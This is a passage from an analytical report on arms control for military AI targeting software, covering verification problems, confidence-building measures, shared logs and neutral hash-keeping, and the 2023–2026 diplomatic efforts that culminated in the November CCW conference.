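| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states have accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone", and targeting software seems to belong there. They judge how distinguishable a technology is by its physical properties, how people develop it, how they deploy it and how quickly they can convert it. Targeting software is hard to distinguish by any of these criteria, since it has no distinctive shape, shares its methods and computers with commercial AI, and may need only a changed setting to convert. It is also becoming integrated with other military functions, so an inspector who opened Maven to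 check its target recommendations might also learn about American supplies and readiness.

Besides telling military software from civilian software, an inspector would have to tell permitted military uses from forbidden ones, a problem Vaynman and Volpe's comparison doesn't cover. An agreement might, for example, allow software to rank targets for an officer to study but not for an officer to approve without review.

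States have sometimes avoided the need for inspections by agreeing to limit only what they could already see. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wanted inspections to confirm that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of the period covered the construction of large warships, which spies could count. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives a later example from negotiations over a nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

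Daley writes about agreements on AI training, but his main proposal applies to targeting too. He wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning that it should reveal whether a state complied and little else. The inspected state should also be able to check what the monitor collected and kept. He accepts that some information will always leak. Better analytical software would worsen this, because a rival could store harmless-looking data and learn more from it later. For example, if an army agreed to report how many targets its software recommended each day, an enemy could infer from a sudden rise that an attack might be coming.

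Adversaries are more likely to agree to measures that limit nothing, which diplomats call confidence-building measures. If a state promises only to describe its software or report accidents, it usually gains less by cheating, so G in the formula is smaller and the other side can accept weaker monitoring. The other side also gets less from the agreement, because a description doesn't stop anyone from using the software.

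### Rules, declarations and forbidden uses

The easiest step for an army is to publish its rules for targeting software and its procedure for reviewing new systems. The United States first published its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. The current version requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy defence secretary can waive most of this process when there is an urgent military need. A rival who reads the directive learns little that would help in an attack.

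A rival can't tell from a published rule whether officers follow it, so publication is most useful when the rule is specific enough that a violation would be recognizable. The American directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is compatible with many kinds of conduct. If a rule instead required a second analyst to open the original imagery for every building, one leaked log could show that an officer had broken it.

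An army could also declare which steps of the targeting cycle it automates. It might state that software nominates buildings and ranks them, that it never nominates people, and that an officer approves each target separately. Such a declaration would expose the army to more risk than publishing a rule would. An enemy that knew software was searching drone video for vehicles would have more reason to build decoys, and one that knew at which step an officer had to approve each target would know where to cause delays.

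Parties to the treaty banning biological weapons have exchanged annual declarations about their laboratories and vaccine plants since 1987. For most of that time, fewer than half sent one in any given year, and no treaty body had the power to verify them. A declaration about targeting software would be just as hard for a rival to check directly. It would still help outsiders, because it would establish that the army had the software and they could compare later leaks with it. An officer's account of approving each name in 20 seconds is more damaging to a government that has declared that analysts examine the evidence for every name.

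States could also rule out certain uses. The best candidate is letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, which no government has much reason to want. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision itself. The earlier promise is broader because it also covers how the decision is informed. Software that wrongly reported incoming missiles could influence a president who still made the final decision.

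Neither promise has any means of verification, and no nuclear power would open its launch system to a rival. But the rule is easy to understand, and CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), an American think tank's study of past agreements, found that simple prohibitions such as "no gas" work better than ambiguous ones. An equally simple rule for conventional targeting is difficult to write. "No target without a human decision" is short, but every army discussed here could say it already complies.

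### Phone calls, ships and exercises

After an accident, a government may want to tell a rival quickly that it did not order an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear accidents. A similar agreement could cover an autonomous drone that crossed a border or attacked the wrong ship. The owner would have to admit a fault and might reveal a weakness that the rival could exploit.

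A rival would see where a drone went but not why, so a government that had meant to attack could blame the software. The rival might also disbelieve a government that blamed the software truthfully. A sealed log would help if both sides had agreed beforehand who could open it. The rival would also have to be willing to talk. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

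Notification would be harder to extend to decision-support software. If a program recommended a school as a target and an officer approved the strike, the attacking state would have to report its own possible violation of the law. The United States did not reply to the UN mission's three letters about Minab, which suggests it would not readily volunteer such a report.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement instead regulated behavior that each side could observe. American and Soviet ships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other's ships, and to give several days' warning of dangerous exercises. Officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit weapons or reveal their designs. Soviet ships still deliberately bumped two American warships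 in the Black Sea in 1988, but both navies kept using the agreement.

The same kind of agreement could set minimum distances for uncrewed ships and aircraft, or forbid them to point weapons at crewed ones. A rival could check these rules with radar and cameras. A rule requiring a drone to show a particular light whenever no person is controlling it would be less reliable, because the rival could see the light but not whether a person was in control. Such an agreement would cover only encounters, so it would not apply to targeting software in a headquarters.

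Foreign observers could see that software in use at military exercises. Under the Vienna Document, a set of commitments among European and North American states and their neighbours, a state must invite foreign observers to exercises involving at least 13,000 troops. Britain could have invited observers into the headquarters that tested Project ASGARD in Estonia in 2025, and an army could host such a visit using invented targets and old imagery. Observers could watch what the software displayed, time the officers' decisions and plant a few errors. They would learn how fast the system was and perhaps how to confuse it, but they wouldn't see a live target.

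The host could assign its most careful officers that day, so good behaviour in the exercise would be only modest evidence of good behaviour in war. Bad behaviour would be more informative, because officers who approved planted errors while foreigners were watching would probably do no better under pressure. States can also avoid the thresholds that trigger observation. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced that 12,700 troops would take part in their Zapad exercise, just below the number at which the Vienna Document required observers. NATO governments believed the true figure was much higher.

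### A common log and someone to keep the hashes

Two armies could agree on which events their software should record without agreeing to share the records. An enemy would learn very little from a published list of the required fields. Apart from the engineering work, the main drawback for each army is that its own country's courts and legislators would know which records to request.

Civil aviation offers a precedent, since countries agree on what flight recorders must capture and investigators therefore know what they should be able to find after a crash. Diplomats have barely begun to develop anything comparable for military systems. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a Brazilian paper suggesting that a technical standard for robots could serve as a building block for confidence-building measures. The standard defines shared terms,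 which states would need before they could agree on shared records.

Allies could start without waiting for their rivals. The United States and Poland will both have Maven, for instance, so they could ask Palantir for the same log. An independent laboratory could test whether the software produced the log correctly. A rival might trust the laboratory's certificate for the version it tested, but would still not know whether an army had turned the log off.

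A neutral body could hold a daily hash of each army's records, from which it would learn almost nothing during the fighting. An army would have to disclose a particular record only later, when the body asked to see it. An army might accept this as insurance because, if an enemy falsely accused it of letting software choose a target, it could open the record and prove that nobody had changed it since the strike.

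But an army that could choose which files to open would open only those that helped its case, just as officials tend to discuss AI when it reflects well on them. The neutral body or the accuser would need some right to choose the files. The two sides would also have to agree on what happens if an army refuses to open them.

States already give sensitive information to a neutral body during wars. Under the Geneva Conventions, they send details of the prisoners of war they hold to the ICRC's Central Tracing Agency, which passes news to the other side. The ICRC set up a special bureau for Russia and Ukraine in 2022, but neither it nor the conventions have ensured that every prisoner is listed. States share these lists partly because each side wants news of its own people. They have no similar reason to share targeting records, and the ICRC might not want to keep them, since being asked to provide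 them as evidence could endanger its access to both armies.

### What could last through a war

These measures are easiest to agree on in peacetime, when they reveal least about how officers will behave. Several would stop when fighting began.

| Measure | Prospects during a war |
|---|---|
| Published rules | The text stays public, but commanders can suspend it by a secret order |
| Declarations of automated functions | They go out of date as software changes, and each update could help the enemy |
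| Ban on automated nuclear launch | Good, because each side has its own reasons to keep control |
| Incident notification | Possible if both sides fear escalation and keep a line open |
| Rules for encounters | Useful between powers that are close to the fighting but not at war with each other |
| Exercise observers | Almost none between enemies |
| Shared logging standards | Good inside each army, if the software makes the record automatically |
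| Hashes held by a neutral body | Possible, if both sides set up the system beforehand and the records stay closed |

The war in Ukraine is discouraging for any agreement that requires visits or regular reports. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the troops massing near Ukraine's border, and Russia did not answer. A year after the invasion, Russia suspended its participation in the transparency measures of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. States had already abandoned three older agreements that had made European security more predictable, including one that let them fly observation flights over each other's territory.

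Some limits hold in wartime, which the CNAS study attributes more to fear of reprisal than to international disapproval. An army refrains from using gas because it expects the enemy to reply with gas. This works only if the enemy notices the violation. Soldiers know when they have been gassed, but not whether software chose the building they were in. Reprisal could therefore help enforce a rule about visible conduct, such as attacks by drones with no pilot, once investigators had examined enough wreckage, but it would do little to enforce a rule about how carefully officers check a list of targets.

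Records are more useful because they don't depend on anyone noticing at the time. An officer who knows a neutral body may open today's file in two years has some reason to read it properly now. A possible audit deters less than the threat of immediate reprisal, and less still if the officer expects to win and never be audited.

### What states have already promised

The existing agreements are either broad and voluntary or, in the case of nuclear launch, very narrow. In February 2023 the United States proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 states, but not China or Russia, had endorsed by the end of 2024. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and asks states to make their software's data sources and design procedures "transparent to and auditable by" their own defence personnel. Endorsing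 states also commit to releasing appropriate information about how they are implementing it, but they decide what is appropriate.

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague the same month. Both the United States and China supported its first call to action. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not. The document's 20 principles included sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security".

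| Agreement or forum | Transparency and verification | Decision-support systems |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Auditing by a state's own personnel, and information that it chooses to release | Covered |
| US-China statement, November 2024 | None | Not covered, apart from a general call for prudence with military AI |
| REAIM summit, February 2026 | Voluntary sharing of information about oversight | Covered |
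| UN exchanges, June 2026 | A subject for discussion, with no duty to disclose | Covered |
| Weapons convention, November 2026 | No measure agreed; two more years of work on an instrument | Outside the working definition |

The informal United Nations exchanges in Geneva in June dealt most directly with the kind of software used in Gaza and Iran. They followed a General Assembly resolution on military AI and included organisations outside government. In its briefing for the exchanges, Human Rights Watch called for immediate transparency about AI's role in the use of force, and for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system. It also proposed work on common practices for auditing and post-attack reviews. In its view, the earlier declarations rely on abstract language about "responsibility" that may obscure what the law already requires.

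The June exchanges could not bind anyone. The one forum that might produce a binding rule is working on a different problem.

### The November conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (1980) has separate protocols for weapons such as blinding lasers, and an expert group under it has worked since 2024 on elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The provisional definition in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers only systems that attack without intervention, so it excludes software that advises an officer. If the officer always presses "approve" without looking, a lawyer could argue that no real intervention took place, but the definition doesn't explain how to prove that.

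A draft from August came closer to requiring records. According to the ICRC (2026), one paragraph called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how autonomous weapons operate. Traceability requires records, but an army could keep them for its own lawyers and never show them to another state. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia pressed to delete or weaken widely supported provisions before the group adopted its report in September. Lex International, which publishes Løvold's newsletter, campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements of the opposing side need some caution. The group had still not released the report's text two days after adopting it, according to New Vision's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

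In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol. A Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee suggested a slower timetable, with a draft protocol by 2028. The convention's review conference opened on 16 November to decide the matter, but Russia blocked the agenda that day in a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported.

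Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both ideas. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The conference agreed to elaborate an instrument by consensus during 2027 and 2028, and Jurist reports that states will decide at the end whether to make it binding.

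Under the convention's consensus rule, any of the 128 parties can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling the result a "significant achievement" while acknowledging that the glass could look half empty. The mandate is an achievement compared with no further talks, but it contains no promise to disclose, record or inspect anything.

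### Why they disagree

The United States prefers voluntary guidelines to a treaty. It has argued for years that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, and that better sensors and automation can protect civilians by making attacks more accurate. In a 2018 paper to the expert group, it urged states not to stigmatise technology that might have these benefits. If American officials are right, a broad ban could lead armies to use cruder weapons. But their argument also strengthens the case for keeping records, since nobody can confirm the benefits without knowing which strikes used the technology and how they turned out.

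Russia also says that existing law is sufficient. At the November conference it cited an earlier paper in which it argued that discussions must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Its delegation head reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing Russia to agree to any negotiations. Russia was testing autonomous drones in Ukraine at the time, so it had an interest in avoiding new limits.

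China has taken a position between the two camps. It has called for major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and said it would support a binding agreement when conditions allow. Its 2022 proposal to the expert group would have banned only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined as those that kill without human control, cannot be stopped once started, attack indiscriminately and learn beyond what people expected. Hardly any army would admit to wanting such a weapon, and the ban would not cover software that recommends targets.

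Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2, joined the consensus on the expert group's September report but put its reservations on record. According to a UN transcript, its delegate said that references to human control created no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct control, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding agreement.

Supporters of a treaty reply that governments did not write the laws of war with automated targeting decisions in mind. They want governments to adopt rules requiring meaningful human control before the weapons become too common to regulate. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador said after the conference. Belgium had warned in October that failure would weaken confidence in the convention.

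The number of states counted as supporting a treaty depends on the question asked. In September 2025, 42 countries said the expert group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by the following September more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 states at the November conference that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The highest figure is the 163 countries that voted for a resolution calling for progress to negotiations in a General Assembly committee on 29 October. Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The resolution referred only to "an instrument", so a state could vote for it without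 wanting a binding treaty.

Supporters could now negotiate in a forum that does not require consensus, as states did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The CNAS study cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's objection that a ban is hard to call successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would give inspectors no more access to Maven, the drones over Zaporizhzhia or Lavender. Its members could still require a standard log in any targeting software they bought, including software from American companies. If enough of them did, suppliers might find it cheaper to build the log into every version they sold.
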